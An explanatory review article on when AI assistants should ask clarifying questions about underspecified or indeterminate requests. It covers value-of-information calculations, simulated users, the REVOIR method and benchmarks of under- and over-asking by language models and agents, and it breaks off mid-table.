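# Limits of clarifying questions as a remedy for indeterminate user intent

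## What a clarifying question is supposed to fix

A clarifying question is one that an assistant, human or AI, asks a user before acting, to learn which reading of a request to follow. AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it), and much recent research tries to make them ask these questions at the right moments. The questions are needed because people leave things out of their requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in linguistics that treats such omission as a common feature of human language, and Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, attribute it partly to brevity and partly to oversight. Even a careful user could not specify everything. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*,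 point out that an image-generation prompt that fixed every shadow and texture might have to be as detailed as the pixels themselves.

A user asks an assistant to "Write a short speech for my sister's wedding" without giving the groom's name or saying whether the speech should be funny or tender, or whether it should mention the siblings' late father. This is an *underspecified request*, one whose wording leaves open a detail that affects what would count as a good result. The gaps all look the same to the assistant, although they are quite different for the user.

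### A name, a tone and a father

The user knows the groom's name but left it out. The name is a fact, not a wish, but it is like the simplest kind of *unstated preference*, one the user already has and could report if asked. If the user had already decided that the speech should be under three minutes and include no stories about old boyfriends, those would be actual unstated preferences. One question is enough to learn them, and the answer would be much the same no matter who asked or how they worded it.

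The tone is harder, because the user may not know whether they want funny or tender until they see a draft. A user has an *unformed preference* when they have no settled view on a detail but might form one through examples, explanation or thought. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely similar case. Someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the first draft wrong without knowing why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant sensibly asks what kind of unique tone, but the user has no idea. An emotional draft turns out to be too much and a cooler one too distant. The user realises only some turns later that they want an essay that is restrained but still personally revealing.

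Suppose the user was not thinking of the father at all when typing the request, and so intended neither to include him nor to leave him out. This is *indeterminate intent*, where no fact about the user at the time of the request settles which reading was meant. If the assistant asks, the user will probably give a sincere answer, perhaps with some feeling. But the user will have made that decision on the spot, and the way the assistant asked may have helped to form it (a *constructed preference*).

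The tone and the father are not sharply different cases. A user who would choose "tender" whatever drafts the assistant showed, and in whatever order, arguably had that leaning all along and needed help to notice it. If the order of the drafts would change the choice, it is hard to say what the leaning was. The question about the father could also go either way, since some users would recognise at once that they could not imagine the speech without him. The assistant and the user can rarely tell from a single conversation whether the user already had a leaning.

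This is different from ambiguity in the wording of a request. Saparina and Lapata give a clear example of ambiguous wording in a database request, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Anyone who reads English can list the two readings without knowing anything about the person who typed the request. That person almost certainly meant one of them, so an ambiguous sentence can have a definite intention behind it. The wedding request has only one grammatical reading, but the person making such a request can still have no intention on a point that matters.

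Researchers define ambiguity and underspecification differently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) locates ambiguity in the words, syntax or meaning of a request, and uses "underspecification" for a mismatch between request and context that leaves several interpretations possible. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) instead calls a request ambiguous if it has several interpretations, and underspecified if the problem is clear but information about the case is missing. *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks for AI agents, comes close to that second usage but adds that the task must be unsolvable without the missing information. By that standard, the groom's name might qualify but the tone would not. Two papers that report results on "underspecified" requests may therefore have tested different things.

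### The case for asking

The case for asking is strong. The user is the authority on what they want, and an assistant can't learn what this sibling wants to say from other people's wedding speeches. Asking also seems worth the short delay, since a question takes a few seconds to answer and a joke that falls flat in front of two families can't be taken back. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) start from the same worry about agents that act in the world, where misreading a request can have irreversible effects.

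Asking also avoids silent guessing. Saparina and Lapata note that language models often commit to one interpretation without indicating that others exist. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a model can assume values for things it never asked about and still answer confidently, and in a long conversation an early assumption like this affects every later turn and comes to light only at the end, if at all. M R and colleagues add that a question returns to the user a decision the model would otherwise have made. Their argument does not obviously require the user to have had a view beforehand.

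M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had an assistant try to recover them by asking one question per detail. An assistant trained for this task recovered 78.2% of the details with questions and 13.6% without. The untrained version recovered 27.7% with questions and 14.8% without. Training did not improve guessing, so the whole gain came from better questions and the answers to them. This is clear evidence that clarifying questions can recover details like the groom's name.

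### What "just ask" takes for granted

The advice to ask a clarifying question assumes that the question has an answer, that the user can report it, that the report is worth the effort, and that the assistant can tell when to ask.

The assumption that a clarifying question already has an answer is so natural that it is usually built into the setup. In the formal model that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use, the user has an intent, written θ, before the conversation begins. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, and each reply from the user raises the probability of the values that made that reply likely. This is correct for the groom's name. It is wrong for the father, but the error is easy to miss because the calculation still runs. The assistant becomes confident that the user wanted the father mentioned all along, when the user came to want it only on reading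 the question.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) requires a clarification to have exactly one answer, which must be among the valid answers to the original question. Two clarifications are equivalent if they lead to the same answer. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" could be answered with Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film or Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Both answers are in the film credits, whatever the user was thinking, and the definition works because the set of valid answers exists before anyone clarifies the question. But if a user asks for a speech, a version that mentions the father and one that leaves him out may both be good, and only the user's wish could make one of them the right one. If the user had no such wish, the clarification selects an answer without revealing one the user already had in mind.

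A user can have a preference without being able to state it on demand. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) describe the usual assumption as an "expert user" who can specify every preference when asked. Their counterexample is a novice buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread) and so cannot answer a question about it. They borrow a classification of features from economics. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience* feature, they need to see examples first, and for a *credence* feature, they need an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

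To check that real people divide up this way, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features. Participants could answer, or ask for examples or an explanation. None of them answered all ten questions directly. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small and the shopping was imaginary. Any non-empty reply also counted as a preference, so we can't tell who had discovered what they liked and who had just filled in the box. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a question alone is always enough. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) offers even weaker evidence for the same conclusion. All 12 of its participants, offered help in finding new things to watch or read, clicked on suggested options in the first round instead of typing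 what they wanted.

People most readily question the assumption that answering takes little effort, because everyone has filled out a form that was too long. A question is generally worth asking when the expected improvement in the result (the *value of information*) exceeds the effort it takes the user to answer. Two features of ordinary use weaken the claim that answering a question takes less effort than fixing a poor draft. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) observes that most people's requests to a chatbot are one-off and count as successful if any one response is satisfactory, so a poor first draft may require only a second try. A draft can also show what information is missing, for example with a blank for the groom's name, in which case the assistant loses nothing by not asking first.

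The last assumption concerns the assistant. Tang and colleagues distinguish the valid answers to a question from the answers a particular model has available. A model with information about only the 2016 film has one answer to the snake question, so it has no reason to ask which film the user meant. They found that more capable models had more of the valid answers available, but that even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Those were factual questions with a checkable list of answers. In the wedding case, the assistant does not know that the father is dead or that he matters to the speech, and nothing in the request indicates either. It could ask something broad ("Is there anyone you would like to mention?"), but it would have to ask every user in order to reach the few for whom the question matters.

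### Simulated users

Much of the evidence about clarifying questions comes from conversations with *simulated users* rather than people. A simulated user is a language model that researchers give a hidden intent and tell to answer an assistant's questions as a person with that intent would. Researchers use simulated users because studies with people are costly, slow and hard to reproduce (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025, *SimulatorArena*), and because training an assistant by trial and error can take many thousands of conversations.

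Applied to the wedding, the method of M R and colleagues would start with a finished speech. A language model breaks the speech into separate details, for example that the groom is called Tom, the tone is tender, and the father appears in the second paragraph. The researchers remove some of these details and have a model rewrite the rest as a short, natural request. The assistant sees only this request. The simulated user has the full list and is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks and to avoid answers that the list does not clearly support. Another model then checks the assistant's finished result, and the score is the share of the missing details that it includes.

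Simulated users are imperfect imitations of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the assistant fixed on a set of customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate varied by almost 9 percentage points. Success rates with simulated customers also differed from those with people in the United States by 15.1 points on average across levels of difficulty. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users disclose more than real ones and are more easily satisfied, which would inflate the measured performance of an assistant that asks questions. Dou and colleagues had more encouraging results. With good profiles of the users, their simulators reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

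Better imitation may well fix these faults, but it would not remove the limit that matters most for indeterminate intent, which comes from the scoring. The assistant's success in a test of this kind can only be scored against the hidden list. Suppose the assistant asks about the father. If he is on the list, the simulated user says yes, and the test treats him as something the user wanted all along. If he is not, a simulator that follows its instructions has nothing to offer, and the question counts as wasted. A real sibling might have stopped, thought about it and decided, but neither version of the test allows for that. Even *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models specifically to behave more like human users, trains them to follow "a defined user intent".

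Two of the newer simulators partly relax the assumption. The simulated shoppers of Saracay and colleagues begin with opinions on only a few features and form more as the assistant shows and explains things, but each has a target item from the start that determines every later opinion. Kim and colleagues give their simulated user a tree of intents, built from a finished piece of work, that runs from vague to specific. The user can voice only the parts that the conversation has uncovered so far. This represents a user who has yet to discover whether they want the speech to be funny or tender, but not one who has no leaning either way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of intent, not its construction, and that real users may lack any initial direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

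Replacing the simulator with real people does not by itself remove the problem. M R and colleagues also ran a study with 76 participants, who did better with the trained assistant than with the untrained one. Each participant tried to reproduce a photograph that stayed in view throughout. M R and colleagues acknowledge that this gave participants a stable target, and that people who delegate a task often have uncertain or changing preferences. Someone describing a photograph can check whether there is a cat on the left, but the sibling with a speech to give has no existing version to check.

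## When an answer is worth the cost of asking

Suppose the person who typed "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" did mean one of the two readings and could say which if asked. Asking may still be a mistake, because the assistant might have guessed right anyway, or the user might have found a wrong list less annoying than a question. Decision theorists worked out how to weigh these possibilities in the 1960s, and two recent methods for language models apply their solution almost unchanged.

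The usual sources are Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966). Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to know when a business should run an experiment, such as sampling a batch of goods, before making a decision. For each possible result, they work out the value of the best decision, then average those values, weighted by the probability of each result. The business should run the experiment if that average exceeds the value of deciding now by more than the experiment costs. Howard's example was a construction company that could pay for information before bidding for a government contract. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy*, a blog post that retells Howard's example, adds a simpler case in which someone deciding whether to sell a share gains nothing from news about the company unless the news could change the decision.

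A clarifying question is an experiment in this sense, and its possible results are the answers the user might give.

### The calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the method out for an AI assistant. Let θ stand for a possible intent, and let the assistant's belief b give each intent a probability b(θ). U(θ, a) is the utility of action a to a user with intent θ. The expected utility of an action, EU(a | b), is the average of U(θ, a) over the intents, weighted by their probabilities. An assistant that acts now should take the action with the highest expected utility, so acting now is worth

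V(b) = max over a of EU(a | b)

If the assistant asks question q and hears answer y, its belief changes to b_y, and the best action under the new belief is worth V(b_y). The assistant doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible ones, where p(y) is the probability of hearing y:

V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference between the two:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

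The assistant should ask only if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking, c.

In the film example, suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the reading that the budget applies to both genres, and 0.3 to the reading that it applies only to thrillers. A list that matches the user's reading is worth 10. A mismatched list still contains some of the right films, so suppose it is worth 4. Acting on the likelier reading is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and acting on the other is worth 5.8, so V(b) is 8.2. A reliable answer guarantees a match and raises the value to 10. The question is therefore worth 1.8, and the assistant should ask if the effort of answering reduces the value to the user by less than that.

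The result depends heavily on the 0.7. If the assistant had good reason to be 95% sure of the first reading, acting now would be worth 9.7 and the same question would be worth only 0.3.

People also give wrong answers, and a later section discusses how often. Suppose 17% of answers are wrong, whichever reading the user has in mind. An assistant that follows the answer then produces a match 83% of the time, which is worth 0.83 × 10 + 0.17 × 4 = 8.98. The question is now worth 0.78, less than half of what it was worth with reliable answers. Following an answer that goes against the assistant's first guess is still the better choice, but only narrowly. After hearing "only thrillers", the assistant should be about 68% sure that the user meant that. If 30% of answers were wrong, that answer would leave the two readings equally likely and the question would be worth nothing.

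### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

A question with no cost never lowers expected value, however unreliable the answers, provided that the assistant knows how unreliable they are. The proof is short. Let a* be the action the assistant would take now. Whatever the user answers, the assistant can still take a*, so V(b_y) is at least EU(a* | b_y) for every answer y. Averaging over the answers gives

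V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) ≥ Σ p(y) · EU(a* | b_y) = EU(a* | b) = V(b)

The second-to-last step holds because the beliefs the assistant might end up with average out to its current belief. In words, the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, and it gains if some answer would lead it to a better action. If no possible answer would change the action, the two sides are equal and the question is worth zero.

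In an appendix to the paper discussed in the last section, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove the same result on the condition that the question changes only the assistant's information, not the available actions or their utilities. This assumption is safe for the film database but less safe for the wedding speech, where a question about the user's late father might change how much a speech without him is worth to the user. A later section considers the consequences. Raiffa and Schlaifer's original setup allows for such cases, since their utility function depends on the experiment and its result as well as on the action and the state of the world. But if the experiment can change the utilities, the assistant can no longer return to its starting position by ignoring the answer, so the proof fails.

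The proof also requires the assistant to interpret answers correctly. If 40% of answers are wrong and the assistant believes all of them, it will produce a match only 60% of the time. Its expected value is then 7.6, which is 0.6 lower than if it had not asked, even though asking carried no penalty.

A language model can't compare every possible action. It drafts a few responses and picks the one it rates highest, so it might fail to draft a good one even after the user answers its question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. If each draft has a probability δ of falling well short of the best response, all K drafts fall short with probability δ to the power K. With five drafts and a δ of one half, that is about 3%. Asking still helps on average if the answer improves the best possible response by more than the expected loss from such failures.

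### When the user can correct a wrong guess

The conversation often continues after the assistant acts, though everything so far has assumed that it ends there. The user looks at the list and types "no, I meant all the horror films". This is a *correction*, a user's reply to a wrong result. The assistant learns about the user's intent from it, just as it would from an answer to a clarifying question.

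Suppose the user can fully repair a mismatch but loses k points doing so, including for the time spent looking at the wrong list. Acting now gives 10 in 70% of cases and 10 − k in the other 30%, or 10 − 0.3k on average. Asking first gives 10 − c, where c is the points lost by asking. Asking is therefore better only if c is below 0.3k. If a correction takes away 1 point, the question must take away less than 0.3, compared with 1.8 when no correction was possible. The limit is lower than k because every user who gets the question has to answer it, while only three in ten would have needed to correct anything. If answering and correcting take the same effort, acting first is always better on average.

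The user has to notice the mistake, however. Someone who asked for all the horror films and got a list of the 20M ones may never realise that some are missing. Suppose users notice half the time, and an unnoticed mismatch stays at 4. With k still at 1, the question is then worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6) = 1.05, more than three times as much as when users notice every error. Acting first is a good policy for results that people can check at a glance, such as a paragraph or a picture, but a much worse one for results that look the same whether they are right or wrong.

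The advice reverses when an action is irreversible. Suppose the request is "Delete horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" and there is no backup, so a correction from the user would come too late. Say a correct deletion is worth 10 and a wrong one −200. Even if the assistant is 99% sure of its reading, acting now has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so a reliable answer is worth 2.1. That is more than the answer was worth for the original request, where the assistant was only 70% sure. If it were 70% sure here, acting would have an expected value of −53. An assistant that couldn't ask should then do nothing, which is worth 0, so a reliable answer would be worth the full 10.

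### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can sometimes answer both interpretations instead of asking or guessing. It could show two short lists, one labelled "budget applies to both genres" and the other "budget applies only to thrillers". If the extra reading reduces the answer's value to the user by r, the answer is worth 10 − r whichever interpretation the user meant. This is better than asking when skipping the irrelevant list is less trouble than replying and waiting. It is better than guessing when r is below 1.8, or below 0.3k if the user can correct a wrong guess.

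Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to respond in this way, with at most five interpretations, each followed by its own answer. They rewarded the model for covering the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for not adding spurious answers to clear ones. It produced all the valid answers for 61% of ambiguous questions about a passage of text and 74% of ambiguous database requests. People who checked a sample judged that about nine in ten interpretations fitted the answers given with them. On the passage questions, the model scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, against a published score of 75.1 for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. This comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because the two systems used different underlying models and the score doesn't measure the time a user needs to find the right answer in a list.

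The drawback appears when requests are clear. When a question about a passage had a single right answer, the model usually included it, but only 41% of the answers it gave were right. Users who had asked a clear question therefore also had to read interpretations they didn't need. For database requests, 75% of the answers were right.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same strategy by accident. One of the models they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to answer an ambiguous question by covering many readings. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it went through the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. When allowed some reasoning before answering, it outscored every method that asked questions, including the one the researchers had designed. They point out that their scoring did not penalise an on-topic answer for its length or for covering readings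 the user didn't have in mind. This amounts to setting r to zero, which favours listing every reading.

Answering every reading of a request works when there are few readings and the answers are short. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more than five interpretations. Three independent yes-or-no details give eight versions of a wedding speech, but the user could settle the details by answering three questions. Asking also helps when a request to delete films is ambiguous, because the assistant can't carry out both readings and then let the user choose.

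### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Researchers often use a simpler criterion and have the assistant ask whichever question should most reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent. This expected reduction is the question's *information gain*, usually measured in bits. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. The budget question gives 0.88 bits because the assistant already considers one reading more likely. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the list for a film festival or for an article, and the same list would do for both. A question about the purpose gives a full bit, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask it first, even though the answer would be worth nothing to the user and the answer about the budget is worth 1.8.

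De Lima and Yang (2026) give a similar example in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*. A recruiter can ask a candidate whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each question can yield one bit of information, but only the answer about relocating is likely to matter to the recruiter.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their formula for the value of a question becomes information gain when costs are zero and the user's utility is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the user's intent. Maximising information gain would therefore be exactly right for a user who wanted the assistant to be sure of their intent and didn't care what it did afterwards.

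Still, information gain has one advantage over the simple calculation above, which considers only one question at a time. Suppose the assistant must guess which of 100 equally likely animals the user is thinking of. A right guess scores 1 point, and each question subtracts 0.05. A yes-or-no question that halves the list raises the chance of a right guess from 1% to 2%, which adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so the question considered alone is not worth asking. But seven such questions are enough to identify the animal, and together they subtract only 0.35. An assistant that looks one question ahead therefore asks nothing, while one that maximises information gain identifies the animal. The correct calculation would consider whole sequences of questions, but open conversation has too many possible sequences for this to be practical.

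Another common rule is a *confidence threshold*, under which the assistant keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure of its answer. But the right threshold depends on what happens if the assistant is wrong. If every horror film in the database has a 20M budget, both readings produce the same list, which the assistant could discover by running both searches. With a 90% threshold, it would still ask the user, because it is only 70% sure which reading they meant. In the deletion example, with the same threshold, it would delete the films without asking, because it is 99% sure.

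Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two guessing games, in which a right answer earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. Each question subtracted 0.05 points in both games. An assistant with a 90% confidence threshold asked 17 questions about the animal, although it had the right guess (an alpaca) by the eighth. In the medical game, it reached the threshold after nine questions and chose the wrong illness. An assistant that used the value of information stopped earlier in the animal game and later in the medical one, and got both right. The two games were hand-picked, so they illustrate how a threshold can fail but not how often it does.

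### A test on four tasks

For a broader test, Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four tasks. The assistant had to guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 conditions starting from a real doctor-patient conversation, predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, and buy a product for someone whose instructions were missing some details ("buy a t-shirt" instead of "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium").

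At each turn, the language model estimated the probability of each possible intent. For a small set of questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, it predicted how a user with each intent would reply. It then re-estimated the probability of each intent given each possible reply, and calculated the value of each question. The assistant asked the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, and stopped when no question was worth that cost. Dong and colleagues compared this assistant with one that never asked, one that asked a fixed number of questions, one that used a confidence threshold, and one instructed to ask when unsure. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and reported the best, which favors those methods because the settings were chosen after the results were known.

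By their count, the value-of-information assistant matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. For example, in flight prediction with GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 0.35 after an average of 1.5 questions, while the best alternative scored 0.32 after three or four. Its largest advantage was 1.36 points on the two guessing games combined, with Gemini-2.5-Flash at a cost of 0.05 per question.

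The count is a little generous. The assistant clearly lost in two conditions, but the detailed results show a simpler method scoring slightly higher in three more, so Dong and colleagues seem to have counted near-ties as matches. In one of these three, shopping with GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.05, the assistant that never asked did best, with 0.54 against 0.52.

Both clear losses came when the cost per question was high. With Gemini-2.5-Flash on the guessing games, at a cost of 0.20 per question, the value-of-information assistant scored −0.96 and the one that never asked scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities would not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it could also choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. In the animal game described above, it estimated the value of its first question ("Is the animal a mammal?") at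 0.26. An assistant that never asked guessed the right animal only 1% of the time, so a correct one-step calculation could hardly have put that value above 0.01 or 0.02. This overestimate may have helped when the cost per question was low, by leading the assistant to ask a first question that looks worthless on its own.

The assistant could also stop too soon. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, it asked roughly 12 questions per animal and guessed 76% of the animals correctly, while an assistant that always asked 20 guessed 87%. The eight extra questions cost 0.08 and added 0.11 to the expected score.

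Dong and colleagues supplied the possible actions and questions in advance so that they could test the decision to ask separately from the wording of the question. For most requests, nobody can supply such a list. Raiffa and Schlaifer had already insisted that formal analysis begins only after someone has used judgement to choose which options to consider. An assistant that never considers the user's father as a possible subject for the speech can't calculate the value of asking about him. De Lima and Yang make a related point about interviews, where an unexpected answer (the candidate "worked at NASA") can lead to questions nobody had planned.

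### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), in which a language model responds to an ambiguous question by listing five things the user might have meant and scoring how well each fits the conversation so far. The model then drafts an answer and five possible clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intents, revises its scores, drafts a new answer and rates it. It asks the best question if the expected rating, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the value of answering now.

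REVOIR also accounts for corrections. If the user can reply to a wrong answer, the value of answering includes the chance of a correction multiplied by the value of the second attempt. REVOIR approximates that chance as one minus the probability of the most likely intent, which would be 0.3 in the film example. This approximation is crude because a user may well be happy with an answer written for a different intent.

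The first test used ambiguous factual questions whose answers depend on a condition, like the one about Santa. A simulated user knew which condition applied, and another language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.495 when it answered immediately. An assistant that had seen the correct answer and paraphrased it scored 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. The table compares three of the methods when the first answer was final and when the simulated user could correct it. REVOIR and its information-gain version had the largest word allowance that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested.

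| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| REVOIR with information gain in place of value | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Prompted model that reasons before each step | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

Once the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, and total interruptions fell from 5.6 to 3.9. The other two methods interrupted the user more in total. This is what the 0.3k rule predicts for an assistant that takes corrections into account. With the tightest word allowance, however, total interruptions rose, because the user made more corrections than REVOIR saved by reducing its questions from 1.9 to 1.0.

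REVOIR's scores are less impressive than its behaviour. On this small model, ordinary prompting did about as well with a similar number of questions. When corrections were possible, it did slightly better than REVOIR but interrupted more. REVOIR had a clearer advantage with larger models. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, the information-gain version and a threshold on uncertainty came close to REVOIR's score but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

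In the second test, a simulated household robot prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles it could consult, and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned for the task (trained further on examples of it) satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Part of REVOIR's gain came from the profiles. Without them, it satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% for the two groups, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with about an eleventh as many questions. With them, it beat the always-asking assistant by six points. These results are consistent with the theorem about free information, which says that an assistant can't do worse by hearing more if it makes the best use of what it hears. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant that asks poor questions or makes poor use of the replies.

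The household test provides little evidence about when to stop asking, because questions carried almost no penalty. Each lowered the score by 0.0005, where satisfying every preference scores 1, so a hundred questions lowered it only as much as a drop of five percentage points in preferences satisfied. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose this low penalty because the earlier methods did not take such a penalty into account. In the factual test, messages carried no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rose with length, so a short question went unpenalized even if it came at a bad moment.

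Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against people. Nine annotators read conversations from the factual test and, in the role of the user, judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that the annotators rejected, and had rejected 10 that they accepted. If real users are more lenient or less observant than the simulated one, the number of corrections will differ, and so will the point at which asking becomes worthwhile. The annotators were also given the user's intent in writing, so the study can't show what happens when users are unsure what they meant.

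Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also made the simulated user inattentive, so that 20% of its replies were non-answers such as "just go with your best guess". REVOIR still performed well. But such replies waste time without misleading the assistant. In the worked example, 17% of answers were wrong, and the assistant could not tell which ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not include confident mistakes of that kind in their experiment.

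The costs in both papers were assumptions, and neither paper measured how much trouble a question is to a real person. Dong and colleagues subtracted a fixed cost for each question from the score, and their assistant used the same cost when deciding whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues scored the quality of the result and counted the questions separately. In one comparison they also subtracted a penalty for each question or correction, trying a range of sizes. The results therefore show how well an assistant can trade quality against an assumed cost or a number of questions, but not what the cost should be. In the film example, an ideal assistant should ask if answering costs the user 0.5 points, but not if it costs 2.

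## Whether language models ask too little or too much

An assistant *under-asks* when it acts without asking a question that was worth asking, and *over-asks* when it asks one that was not. Researchers mostly criticize language models for under-asking, and they are right about models that nobody has encouraged to ask. But many of these models are also bad at telling which requests need a question. Encouragement makes some of them ask more often, but many of the extra questions can be about requests that were already clear.

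Few researchers can strictly measure whether a model asks too little or too much, because they don't know how much trouble a question would cause a real user. Most instead check whether a request lacked information and whether the model asked for it.

### Ambiguous factual questions

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sampled 1,000 short questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions have more than one valid answer. Of these, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of several film versions. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate run, judged whether each was ambiguous.

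Eight of the ten models seemed to recognise ambiguity, correctly labelling between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When their task was to answer, however, the models typically just answered more than 95% of the time. Seven of the ten asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so on about 5%. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise when a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

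The models were poor at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but it gave the same label to 62% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 70% and 68%, so its label carried almost no information. Each model's average accuracy across the two kinds of question was between 51% and 62%, where chance would give 50%. If the models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, six of the ten would have asked about more than half of the clear questions. They actually asked about few questions, and some models were no better at choosing which ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones (4.9%).

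The models may have asked so few clarifying questions partly because of the setup. Su and Cardie told them to answer, which discourages a reply that only asks. They also had another model classify the replies, with instructions to label any reply that answered without asking or refusing as a plain answer. A reply that named the star of each *Annie* film would therefore get the same label as one that picked a film without saying so, though the first might serve the user better than a question would.

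Su and Cardie also tested the models with relevant Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose for nearly all of them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on only 0.3% of ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%, and Haiku's rate roughly halved. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable without making them less ambiguous, since an encyclopedia can list the cast of every *Annie* film but not which film the user had in mind.

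These results describe old models. Su and Cardie list GPT-4.1 and other models from the same period or earlier, although one appendix table has two Claude 4.5 models where the text has Claude 3.5. More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions, such as searching files and editing code.

### Hiding part of an agent's task

A wrong answer about *Annie* takes seconds to correct, but an agent that misreads a request may spend hours building the wrong thing. Researchers test whether agents ask in time by hiding part of a complete task and giving that part to a simulated user, who can supply it if asked.

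Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 software bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used coding test. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people plant several gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. The 285 incomplete tasks in *LHAW* include coding, office work and tasks that require online tools. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used 750 short programming problems, each made vague in three different ways. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000.

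The tests differ in what they charge for a question and in which errors they can detect.

| Test | How information was removed | What asking cost | How missed questions were scored | How needless questions were scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambig-SWE* | GPT-4o shortened each report, dropping code and error messages | Nothing except some of a limited number of turns | Share of shortened reports on which the agent did not ask | Share of complete reports on which it asked |
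| *HIL-BENCH* | People removed, blurred or contradicted three to five details | A lower score for the quality of questions | Share of gaps the agent never asked about | Share of questions that matched no gap |
| *LHAW* | A language model deleted one or two details | Nothing, but the results include the gain per question | Another model reviewed the conversation | Another model reviewed the conversation |
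| *ClarEval* | GPT-4o removed the goal or constraints, or made a term vague | More turns, which count as less efficient | Share of missing details the agent did not recover | Only through the extra turns |
| *SWE-Clar* | The opening request left out requirements known to the client | Nothing, with no limit on questions | Tests of the software and of the agent's grasp of the requirements | Not scored |

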